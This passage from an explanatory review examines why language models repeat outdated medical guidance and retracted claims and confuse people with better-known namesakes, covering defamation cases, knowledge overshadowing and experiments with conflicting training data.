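This suggests that leading models can reproduce a large amount of superseded treatment advice. It doesn't prove that they would choose it over current advice, because the answer options date from the time of the old guideline. If the current treatment isn't among them, the old answer may be the best one available.

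Huang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current recommendations that it had rejected. Its score on the outdated lung cancer questions fell from 32.7 to 23.2 percent, which alone would have made the training look like a failure, but its accuracy on lung cancer in a new test with current answers rose from 44.8 to 58.4 percent.

### Answers that mix old and new guidance

A model may also mix revised and outdated advice. If a guideline changed both a drug and the age at which patients should start taking it, a response might name the new drug with the old age. The three verdicts in MedChangeQA can't capture such an answer.

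Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, looked for these mixtures in free-text answers. They extracted 1,709 changed recommendations of 12 kinds from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled. In the main experiment, the model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 graded the response.

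Qwen3-4B's responses reflected the general direction of the change in 90.8 percent of cases but included everything important in only 58.5 percent. Outdated content remained in 5.9 percent, and 4.5 percent combined incompatible parts of the old and new guidance. Most incomplete answers therefore omitted details, such as a condition on who should receive a treatment, without repeating outdated advice.

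Outdated content persisted in 10.7 percent of cases where a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.6 percent where it had extended one to more patients and 9.2 percent where it had restricted one to fewer, compared with 3.0 percent where it had added a new one. The 10.7 and 3.0 percent figures each represent about 16 responses, because additions were far more common than changes in strength or certainty. The difference remained after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for the length of the texts, their similarity and the years between versions.

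One likely reason is that an addition leaves little old advice to keep. When a guideline changes "doctors should offer" to "doctors may consider", nearly all of the old sentence is still valid, and the model has to detect one changed phrase. This is more a reading problem than a memory problem. Explicitly instructing the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent and mixed answers from 4.5 to 2.7 percent, but hardly changed the share of complete updates.

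The problem also affects larger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models tested, reflected the change in 98.0 percent of responses but included all of it in only 77.9 percent. Two physicians graded 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses, and their grades showed a larger gap between partial and complete updates than GPT-5's grades did. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete responses clinically incorrect.

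### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what the models had in front of them.

| Study | What the prompt contained | What counted as outdated | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladika and colleagues | A question with no date and three possible verdicts | The verdict of an earlier review | 32–41% |
| Guan and colleagues | The name and year of the newer guideline, with five options | The older guideline's recommendation | 8–27% |
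| Zeng and colleagues | The old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline | Superseded guidance left in the answer | 6% (Qwen3-4B) |

The percentages fall as the prompt contains more help, but they aren't directly comparable. A model can choose the right recommendation from a list even if it couldn't have produced that recommendation unprompted, and the year in the question may help, as it does with office-holders. Stored knowledge matters even less when the prompt contains the new evidence. The 10.7 percent in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would give outdated advice from memory.

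The newer guidelines in the multiple-choice test vary in age, with the oldest dating from 2008. As with office-holders, writers have had time to produce plenty of text about the new version when the change is old, but not when it is recent. An explanation based on how often each version appears in text is therefore compatible with models that know most current guidance well but still repeat superseded advice on recent changes. None of these studies counted the text behind each competing answer, so the explanation remains plausible but untested.

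### Retracted claims

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws it from the scientific record, for example because of fraud or serious mistakes. A retraction removes the paper's support for a claim but does not necessarily show that the claim is false. Unlike an updated review, it often provides no new answer.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) extracted 61 claims from well-known retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. The model rated 12 claims true every time and 38 true at least once. All but three of the retractions predated the model's training cutoff.

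Many of the claims may be true, but the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah is known to be false. The species was described from a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. Thelwall and colleagues treat the model's answer as an example of certainty about a false claim. The model was more careful about prominent health controversies. It cast doubt on five claims in all ten answers it gave for each. All five were about health or medicine, and three concerned COVID-19. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from a large amount of text on COVID-19 or had special safeguards, whereas few people had reason to write about the cheetah again.

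In another test, the same team had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 papers, most of them retracted, from their titles and abstracts. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction. The team had also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and the model gave these scores close to the minimum. The model could evidently respond to a retraction notice in the prompt, but it showed no sign of recalling one from training.

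Models often fail to recognize retracted papers even when asked directly. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. The models wrongly identified 82 to 88 percent of the papers as not retracted. All three were wrong about 125 papers and right about 14. If their answers had been independent, all three would have been right about fewer than one paper on average, so they had probably learned about the same few famous cases.

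Some of the wrong answers seem to come from reading the question too literally. The models often explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, as if the task were to search the text for a notice. A model that fails to mention a retraction also doesn't necessarily believe the retracted claim.

Models apparently sometimes learn that an author's work is suspect without learning which papers were retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, and by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Joachim Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5 percent of those by the other J. Boldts.

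Removing a retracted claim from a trained model is difficult, partly because many different questions can elicit it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote differently worded questions about 141 claims from 91 retracted papers and divided the questions into two sets. They kept only questions for which the open model OLMo 3 7B already gave the retracted paper's answer, so its high initial scores don't measure how many retracted claims it had learned. They then trained the model to stop giving those answers on one set and tested it on the other.

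One common unlearning method reduced exact agreement with the retracted papers from 88 to 45 percent on the questions used for training, but only from 85 to 78 percent on the other set. When the two sets were swapped, more of the forgetting carried over to the questions not used for training. A different method applied to Llama 3 8B suppressed the answers on both sets but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65 to 51 percent.

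Unlike the evidence for "vegetative electron microscopy", consistent answers to reworded questions suggest that a model has learned more than a fixed string. But many of the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a model might guess a plausible scientific result without having learned the claim.

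## People and things mistaken for better-known ones

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, used to work for Note Printing Australia, a banknote company linked to the country's central bank, and helped expose bribery there. In early 2023 he learned that ChatGPT described him as one of the culprits. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT falsely told voters their mayor was jailed for bribery* (2023), its output included false claims that he had paid bribes to foreign officials, pleaded guilty and gone to prison.

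The free version of ChatGPT had no web search at the time, so the claim came from stored knowledge. TRT World's *'Horrified': Australia mayor mulls first defamation case against ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a legal notice on 21 March, and that ChatGPT still gave a similar false answer when the news agency AFP asked a comparable question on 6 April. Nobody published how often ChatGPT gave the false answer, so the error's stability under repeated sampling is unknown.

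ChatGPT named Hood among those found guilty in the bribery case (Fortune, 2023). Hood says that nobody had ever suggested he was complicit, so the model probably didn't copy the claim from its training data. The error more likely came from accurate news stories about the scandal, which would have put his name close to words such as "bribery" and "guilty" that applied to other people. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation against the training data.

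### Mix-ups in AI search summaries

In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Its leaders had read online that he was a sex offender, and MacIsaac blames a Google AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the search results, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland. Google later amended the result. MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the case in July, according to Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

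An AI Overview draws on retrieved pages as well as stored knowledge, and it is unclear from the published accounts which caused this error. If the model merged two people's pages while summarising them, the case is not evidence of a false belief in its weights. Nor has anyone reported that the error returned after Google corrected it.

A similar error does seem to have returned in the case of James Keene, a former prisoner who informed on the suspected serial killer Larry Hall for the FBI. In a lawsuit against Google, described in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene alleges that AI Overviews in May and June 2025 said he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the false claim. His amended complaint, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026),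 alleges that the claim about a life sentence reappeared in June 2026, about a year after Google apologised. He has not yet proved these allegations in court.

The false details look like facts about Hall that the system attached to Keene. Any accurate account of Keene's life has to mention Hall, so a model could make this mistake by misreading a correct page.

### Names, wording and association

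Language models can confuse two people or things in at least three ways. The simplest is when the two have the same or nearly the same name. Microsoft's Bing produced a short biography that combined Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran, with Jeffrey Battle, who belonged to a group that tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 2001. Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, describes the lawsuit that followed.

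A model can also confuse a rare entity with a more common one when the two share some wording but not a name. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model's answer was Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

In other cases, the model disregards part of the question because other words in it are strongly associated with a famous answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked a Qwen model for a very famous African machine learning researcher, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Hood's case seems closest to this, because ChatGPT had the right person and scandal but gave him the role usually associated with words like "bribery".

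More context should help when two people share a name, since a date of birth or a profession can show which one the user means. Added context is less likely to help when the model is already ignoring part of the question.

### How one fact overshadows another

Knowledge overshadowing is a language model's tendency to state a common fact in place of a rarer one that shares part of its wording. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to both the scaling laws paper example and the African researcher example. They argue that it can occur even when every statement in the training data is true.

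In one task, the training data contain six invented events, each paired with the same question about where it happened. The answer is Dubai for five of them and Istanbul for the sixth. A model trained on this data tends to answer "Dubai" for the sixth event too.

In general, each training statement consists of shared words X, distinguishing words x and an answer Y. There are m statements in which X and x_a lead to the frequent answer Y_a, and a smaller number n in which X and x_b lead to the rarer answer Y_b. Overshadowing occurs when a model receives X with x_b and still answers Y_a. Zhang and colleagues measure it in three steps:

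1. Find the recall rate RR, the probability that the model answers Y_a when given x_a, which is correct.
2. Find the hallucination rate HR, the probability that it answers Y_a when given x_b, which is wrong.
3. Divide the second by the first to get the relative hallucination rate, R = HR/RR.

R measures how far the model ignores the words that should change its answer. If the model makes full use of those words, HR and R are both zero. If it ignores them completely, it gives Y_a equally often in both cases and R is 1. For example, with five Dubai events and one Istanbul event, a model that ignored the events but matched the frequency of the answers would say "Dubai" with a probability of 5/6 every time.

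Overshadowing is a departure from the frequencies in the data, where x_b is always followed by Y_b.

### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Relative popularity, m/n: how many frequent statements there are for each rarer one |
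| L | Relative length: the number of tokens in the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the number in the distinguishing words |
| S | Model size, in parameters |
| α, β, γ | Constants that set how steeply R rises |
| P_c, L_c, S_c | Constants that mark where each line reaches R = 0 |

Given the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", a model neglected the word "singer" and answered "Kim Jong Un". Zhang and colleagues count one token for "singer", the distinguishing word, and six for the rest. The prompt's relative length, L, is the total divided by the tokens in the distinguishing word, or 7/1 = 7.

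Doubling the popularity ratio adds a fixed amount to R:

α log(2P/P_c) − α log(P/P_c) = α log 2,

or about 0.69α with natural logarithms. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore adds as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1, although the second step takes far more extra text. Doubling the relative length adds β log 2 in the same way, and doubling the model size adds γ log 2.

The law can only hold over a limited range. R shouldn't exceed 1, since the model would then give the frequent answer more often where it was wrong than where it was right. The ratios in the experiments ran from 2:1 to 100:1, about 5.6 doublings. If the law holds over that whole range, each doubling can add at most 1/5.6 to R, or about 18 percentage points.

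### How well the law predicts errors

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on sentences of randomly chosen tokens, so that they could control exactly how often each statement occurred. They varied one quantity at a time, keeping the popularity ratio and relative length at 5:1 unless that was the quantity being varied.

They then used the fitted lines to predict the error rates of existing models that they had finetuned on artificial facts in ordinary English. The tasks involved times, places, gender, negation, logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. The predictions were close, considering that the law came from sentences with no meaning. On average, the predicted rate differed from the actual one by 8.0 percent of the actual rate, which is the difference between a prediction of 54 percent and a result of 50 percent.

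These conditions are still far from ordinary training. The models went through a small dataset 40 times, and its frequent and rare statements had almost the same form. Web text has few such closely matched pairs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't precisely measure how popular a piece of knowledge is there.

They did look for overshadowing in OLMo, using its public training data. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both men. The team counted 431 mentions of the male combination in the training data and none of the female one. Since the model also correctly named Fei-Fei Li, the count must have missed some relevant text. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein, although affirmative mentions outnumbered negative ones by only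 1.6 to 1. A few selected questions can show that such errors happen in a model trained on web text, but they don't test the law.

Larger models overshadow more. This is the most surprising part of the law, because Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorize more of their training text, so they might be expected to remember exceptions better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models also compress information more efficiently and so merge rare facts into frequent ones. Their theoretical argument is a bound on a model's prediction error for the *frequent* facts that tightens as P and L increase. The bound is compatible with the experiments, but it doesn't imply a logarithmic relationship or show that predictions of the rarer facts must get worse.

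### Decoding against the dominant answer

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no further training, called CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge). It works as follows:

1. Hide one token of the prompt at a time, and compute the probabilities of the next token with and without it.
2. If the model's predictions are much the same either way, treat the hidden token as overshadowed.
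3. Score each plausible next token by the logarithm of its probability with the full prompt minus the logarithm of its probability with the token hidden, and choose the highest score.

A token counts as plausible if it has at least 1 percent of the probability of the likeliest one.

Suppose "Bengio" has a probability of 0.60 when the question includes "African" and 0.75 when it doesn't, while a correct name has 0.10 and 0.02. Greedy decoding chooses Bengio. Under CoDA, Bengio scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 and the correct name scores ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61, so CoDA chooses the correct name. The method works only if the model has learned the correct name.

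The largest gain over greedy decoding was 27.9 percentage points on the team's own overshadowing data, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 13.1 on MemoTrap. NQ-Swap gives a model passages in which a different name replaces the original answer, and MemoTrap includes requests to end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word. The smallest gain on any task was 5.5 points. The 27.9-point gain took Mistral 7B from 21.6 to 49.5 percent correct.

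Another method in the comparison draws several answers and picks the one most consistent with the rest. It lowered Llama 2's score on five of the seven tasks, which makes sense if most of the answers share the error caused by overshadowing, since voting can't correct it then.

### Are the wrong answers more popular?

Zhang and colleagues decided for themselves which facts were frequent. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, instead examined models' errors about real films, songs and basketball players. They asked six models for a film's director, a song's performer and a player's birthplace. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the entity in the question and the answer.

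About 40 to 70 percent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer, and 20 to 40 percent named something that co-occurred more often with the entity in the question. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. The table adds the results for the other five models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen families.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
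|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5: median popularity of the correct answer, where the model was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5: median popularity of its wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Other models: wrong answers more popular than the correct one | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Other models: wrong answers that co-occur more often | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

If a model picked wrong answers from the same pool as the right ones, regardless of popularity, about half would be more popular than the correct answer. The figures for films and songs are mostly close to half, and GPT-3.5's wrong directors were typically much less popular than the right ones. Only the birthplaces clearly support the idea that models default to famous answers. Even there, a large city is a sensible guess when a player's birthplace is unknown, because many people are born in large cities.

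Even the lower co-occurrence percentages, of 5 or 10 percent, are evidence that association plays a role, because they are probably higher than chance would produce. A randomly chosen director would hardly ever appear in the same articles as a given film, let alone more often than its real director. But in the great majority of errors about films and songs, the wrong answer did not co-occur with the film or song more often than the right one did, so association explains at most a minority of these errors.

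Association also affects how confident a model is in a wrong answer. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a model's answer. Among GPT-3.5's wrong answers, the correlation between confidence and co-occurrence was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after adjusting for popularity. It was between 0.14 and 0.46 for the other models, and close to zero or slightly negative for birthplaces. The correlation was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones.

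High confidence of this kind doesn't make an answer stable. Wrong answers had an average token probability of 0.77, but when the team sampled more answers at temperature 1 and scored how well they agreed, wrong answers averaged only 0.32 out of 1. One reason is that token probabilities multiply, so a four-token name with a probability of 0.77 per token has a total probability of about 0.35. Most of these mistakes would therefore not persist under repeated sampling. Those most likely to persist are the ones in which the wrong name is closely associated with the subject of the question.

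Co-occurrence can also help detect errors. Adding the co-occurrence count to a detector that used only the model's confidence raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. Ni and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations and that Wikipedia is only a stand-in for training data they couldn't inspect.

### Do models keep namesakes apart?

A model can only avoid confusing namesakes if it represents them differently. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether five models do this by examining their internal activations as they processed names in sentences. They measured how well mentions of the same entity clustered separately from mentions of others. For ambiguous names, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is complete separation.

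Language models use context to distinguish entities that share a name. At the bottom of the network, Llama 2 7B mixed up mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, but by the eighth layer it clearly separated them. Its overall score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87 over the same layers. Models scored lower, between 0.66 and 0.8, at recognising one entity under different names.

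Sakata and colleagues used the correct labels to find the 20 dimensions that best separated the entities. Their results therefore show that the activations contain information that distinguishes them, but a model may fail to use it when answering a question.

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, found this kind of failure. They chose 49 names that can each refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing, and confirmed that six models could describe both meanings. They asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and checked whether each model chose the right one.

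| | Name alone | Name with its type ("company Apple") |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning the model prefers | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other meaning | 74.5% | 85.1% |

The preferred meaning was usually the one with more Wikipedia page views. None of the models gave a birth date when asked for "the date of birth for Boeing", although the company has only about 1.5 times as many page views as its founder. They did better with Tesla and Disney, where the person has more page views than the company. Even when the prompt specified "a person Boeing", Mixtral still described Boeing as a corporation.

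The larger models did better in this test. Gemma 7B chose the right meaning 78 percent of the time, Llama 3 70B 90 percent and GPT-4o 92 percent. This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that overshadowing increases with model size. But Sedova and colleagues kept only names whose two meanings every model had already learned, while the models in the overshadowing experiments had to learn the rare fact from very few examples. A larger model might be worse at learning an exception in a small dataset and still better at using one it has learned well.

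Telling a company from its founder is easier than telling two people apart, because the question indicates whether it is about a company or a person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) includes five pairs of historical people with identical names, from sources on the Mongol world. When five models were given only the names, which contain no information that could separate the people, none identified any pair as different people. Once they had evidence from the sources, such as dates and family ties, none of the models treated a pair as one person.

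*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that current models reliably take a slightly misspelled name to mean the famous person it resembles. This is useful when the user has made a typo, but a real person like Jeffery Battle risks being mistaken for someone better known. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also claimed to recognise 14 to 20 percent of invented names.

### A single attribute or a whole biography?

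If a model credits a little-known person with a famous namesake's profession, it might also give that person the namesake's birthplace, spouse and awards. One false identification would then produce many wrong answers that are consistent with each other. No study appears to have tested whether models do this or transfer only single attributes.

The closest evidence is from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), which uses 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entities on average. Given such a name, models can write a biography that combines true claims about different people, which is different from mistaking one person for another. However, a prompt that contains only an ambiguous name doesn't specify which person to describe, and this may be why the models mix them.

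ChatGPT's output correctly linked Hood to the banknote company, but its false claims about him formed a consistent story of bribery, a guilty plea and prison. According to his lawyer, the story also included payments he had authorised to an arms dealer to win a contract in Malaysia. Hood said that nothing of the kind appeared anywhere else. If so, at least part of the story was confabulated rather than taken from another person's biography.

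According to Keene's complaint, Google answered a question about his net worth by saying that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". The false identity seems to have affected the answer to a different question. But the system did not consistently treat him as Hall. Other overviews in 2026 allegedly described him as a drug dealer, which exaggerates his own past and has nothing to do with Hall.

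A proper test would ask about several facts in separate conversations and compare the errors with the model's behaviour on facts it knows, because models can be incoherent about true facts too. Sedova and colleagues asked models to confirm information they had just given, and Mistral did not confirm all of its own statements for more than 30 percent of names in their preferred meaning and 60 percent in the other. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave that date as his birthday.

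Suppose a tester asks a model for four attributes of each of many little-known people, and the model gives the famous namesake's version of each attribute half the time. If it transfers attributes independently, it will get all four wrong for only one person in 16. If it replaces the whole identity, it will get all four wrong for about half the people and none wrong for the rest.

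## Training data that give both a right and a wrong answer

Hardly any of the studies of office-holders, medical reviews and namesakes counted how much of the training text supports each answer. As *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out, it is hard to estimate how often a fact occurs in a modern training set, even with full access to the data. Researchers can avoid this by writing the training data themselves and deciding how often each answer appears. They can then test whether training favours the right answer when a wrong one is equally common.

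### Mathematics problems solved twice

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the training data, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one in the same format.

In one version of the data, the errors are random. For example, a step that should read 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 ends in 2x + 11 instead, and nothing in the problem predicts the wrong number. In the other, the errors are coherent, meaning one false rule produces all the errors in problems of the same type. One such rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which leaves the second term unmultiplied. A model that has learned this rule can predict the wrong answer to a problem it has never seen.

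### Measuring a preference for the right answer

The obvious test, comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of the wrong solution in the training data, favours the correct solution whenever the error could have taken several forms.

Suppose a problem has 12 possible random errors, about the average in this experiment, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error goes with this problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each error about 4.2 percent (50/12). The correct solution is then 12 times as likely as any single error, even though the errors together have a probability of 50 percent.

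Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the data could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data gives half its probability to the correct solution and half to wrong ones. It therefore scores exactly 0.5, whether the wrong half falls on the one error in the data or is spread over all possible errors. The table shows how a model that spreads that half evenly would score on both measures.

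| Possible errors | Probability of each error | Correct solution's share against one error | Correct solution's share against all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 80% | 50% |
| 12 | 4.2% | 92% | 50% |

### Random and coherent errors at equal frequency

Krestnikov trained four models of each size on each version of the data. The table gives the average share of probability for the correct solution.

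| Parameters | Random errors: against all possible errors | Random errors: against the one in the data | Coherent errors | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors are random, the largest model has a real but modest preference for the correct solution, 9 percentage points above the 50 percent that frequency alone would produce. Comparing the correct solution with only the error in the data would have given a preference of 27.6 points, about three times as large. Another common measure, the share of problems on which the model ranks the correct solution above the wrong one, was 87.4 percent.

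The smaller models show no preference for the correct solution on this measure. Their scores are far below 50 percent, but this doesn't mean that they prefer errors, because small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. When Krestnikov trained models on similar arithmetic problems without any wrong solutions, the correct solution's share was 99.7 percent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 percent at 3.5 million. The measure could therefore miss a small preference for the truth in the smaller models. On a second set of data, in which right and wrong solutions belonged to different problems, models already preferred the right solutions at 12 million parameters, with a score of 57.6 percent, and scored 59.4 percent at 86 million.

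Models of all sizes show no preference for the correct solution over coherent errors. The scores are slightly below 50 percent because the false rules produce somewhat shorter solutions, and shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. When the two solutions have the same length, the scores are closer to 50 percent.

The models favored the correct solution over one false rule even when both were equally frequent, which did not happen with the main false rules. This rule added the same fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct solution's share was 62.6 percent in the smallest model and 55.6 percent in the largest, although there was only one possible error and the lengths matched. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

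The kind of error also affected what the models wrote. Under greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of test problems, compared with 35.5 percent for those trained with coherent errors. Part of this gap may not reflect a preference for truth, because when wrong answers are split among many alternatives, the correct one can be the single most likely answer without having gained any probability.

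### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov also tested whether predictability explains the difference between random and coherent errors, using larger models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and scoring them on new problems. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, one of which appeared in the training data. Krestnikov varied how that answer was chosen.

| How the data chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
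|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula using all the numbers in the problem, which the models did not learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three final digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| By the final digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer had a small advantage only when the models couldn't predict the error. The formulas in the second and last rows are both deterministic, so the advantage depends on whether the model can learn the pattern. The advantage against random errors is no larger here than in the model with 86 million parameters, so there is no sign that it grows with model size.

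The 43 to 45 percent in the last row doesn't show that the models preferred the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer had about 43 percent of the probability. That was 64 percent of what it and the selected wrong answer had between them, so the selected wrong answer had roughly 24 percent. The remaining third or so went to wrong answers that didn't fit the pattern. The model's arithmetic predictions may simply have been less certain, and Krestnikov says the saved results aren't enough to distinguish this from a shift towards the false system.

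### The withdrawn compression explanation

The first version of the paper explained the preference for truth by compression. A model that predicts text well could also be used to compress it, because predictable text takes less information to record. Correct solutions all follow from a few rules, while random errors have to be memorized one by one. If training favours whatever takes less information to store, it should favour the truth over random errors, and this preference should grow with the complexity of the false system.

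Krestnikov withdrew this last claim after measuring all possible errors. In one experiment, the smallest models learned from data with one, two or up to ten false rules, with a rule picked at random for each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the models ranked the correct solution first on 79 percent of problems, up from 47 percent, which had looked like strong support for the claim. But the correct solution's share against all the errors hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, because the second rule only split the errors' share between two wrong answers.

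The other experiment used a single false rule that relied on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. As the table grew, the correct solution's share in the 86-million-parameter model rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when compared with the one error in the data, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when compared with all possible errors. Compression could still explain the difference between random and coherent errors, but neither experiment supports that explanation.

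### Wikipedia with the names changed

Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the training text was correct. In the other half, a program replaced names, dates and numbers, either at random or by a fixed scheme that always changed France to Japan and Paris to Tokyo.

With the fixed scheme, the models gave the true version of a new paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of cases, depending on model size, so training didn't filter out a consistent substitution in natural text either. A consistent substitution can produce true sentences, such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", so this doesn't quite test true facts against false ones.

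With random replacement, the models preferred the true paragraph in about 70 percent of cases, but this result is almost uninformative. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items, each with many possible substitutes, so a model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would choose the true version nearly every time. Adding up the probabilities of all the false versions is impossible for most paragraphs. Krestnikov tried it for paragraphs with a single name, which had about 2,800 possible substitutes. Even a model trained only on correct text gave the true version at most 5.6 percent of the total probability. It is therefore still unknown whether training favours true facts over randomly wrong ones in ordinary prose.

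### Changing the ratio

When a coherent error is more common than the truth in the training data, a model tends to assign the error a higher probability. Krestnikov's smallest models assigned the wrong solution a higher probability than the right one in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the training solutions were wrong, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent were wrong.

Random errors need a much larger majority to outweigh the correct answer. In one test, each problem had one correct solution and four different wrong ones. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 20 percent of the probability, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent. The wrong solutions averaged at most 16 percent each, so the correct one would usually still be the most likely.

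These models had learned nothing before they saw the conflicting solutions. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) instead started with Qwen2.5 models that had already learned the correct answers. It trained them further on texts about 52 well-known facts, for example that hockey players hit a rubber puck. Some of the texts gave a plausible wrong answer, such as a ball instead of a puck. The texts imitated news stories, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other styles.

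| False share of the further training | Answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

At every ratio of false to correct text, about 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither version. At 50 percent false text, the correct answer was somewhat more common than the false one on average, as expected if the original training favored it. That advantage was limited, given how often these facts must have appeared in the models' earlier training.

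The models often kept the correct answer through much of the training and then switched to the false one within a short period. When they were trained only on false text, the shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. They also gave the false answers to several forms of the question, so they had learned more than a fixed string. When Churina and colleagues asked in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before but more often gave neither the correct nor the false answer.

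Some evidence suggests that the errors became coherent for a time. Early in the further training, models that reasoned step by step reached the false answer with arguments that supported it. They could also justify a false answer that the researchers supplied, for example by stating that helium has four protons (it has two). This is weaker evidence, because a model might justify any answer it was told to justify. Later, the explanations broke down into repetition, but the models still gave the false answers. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning also fell sharply, so by then the training had damaged more than the models' recall of the 52 facts.

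### Biographies that contradict each other

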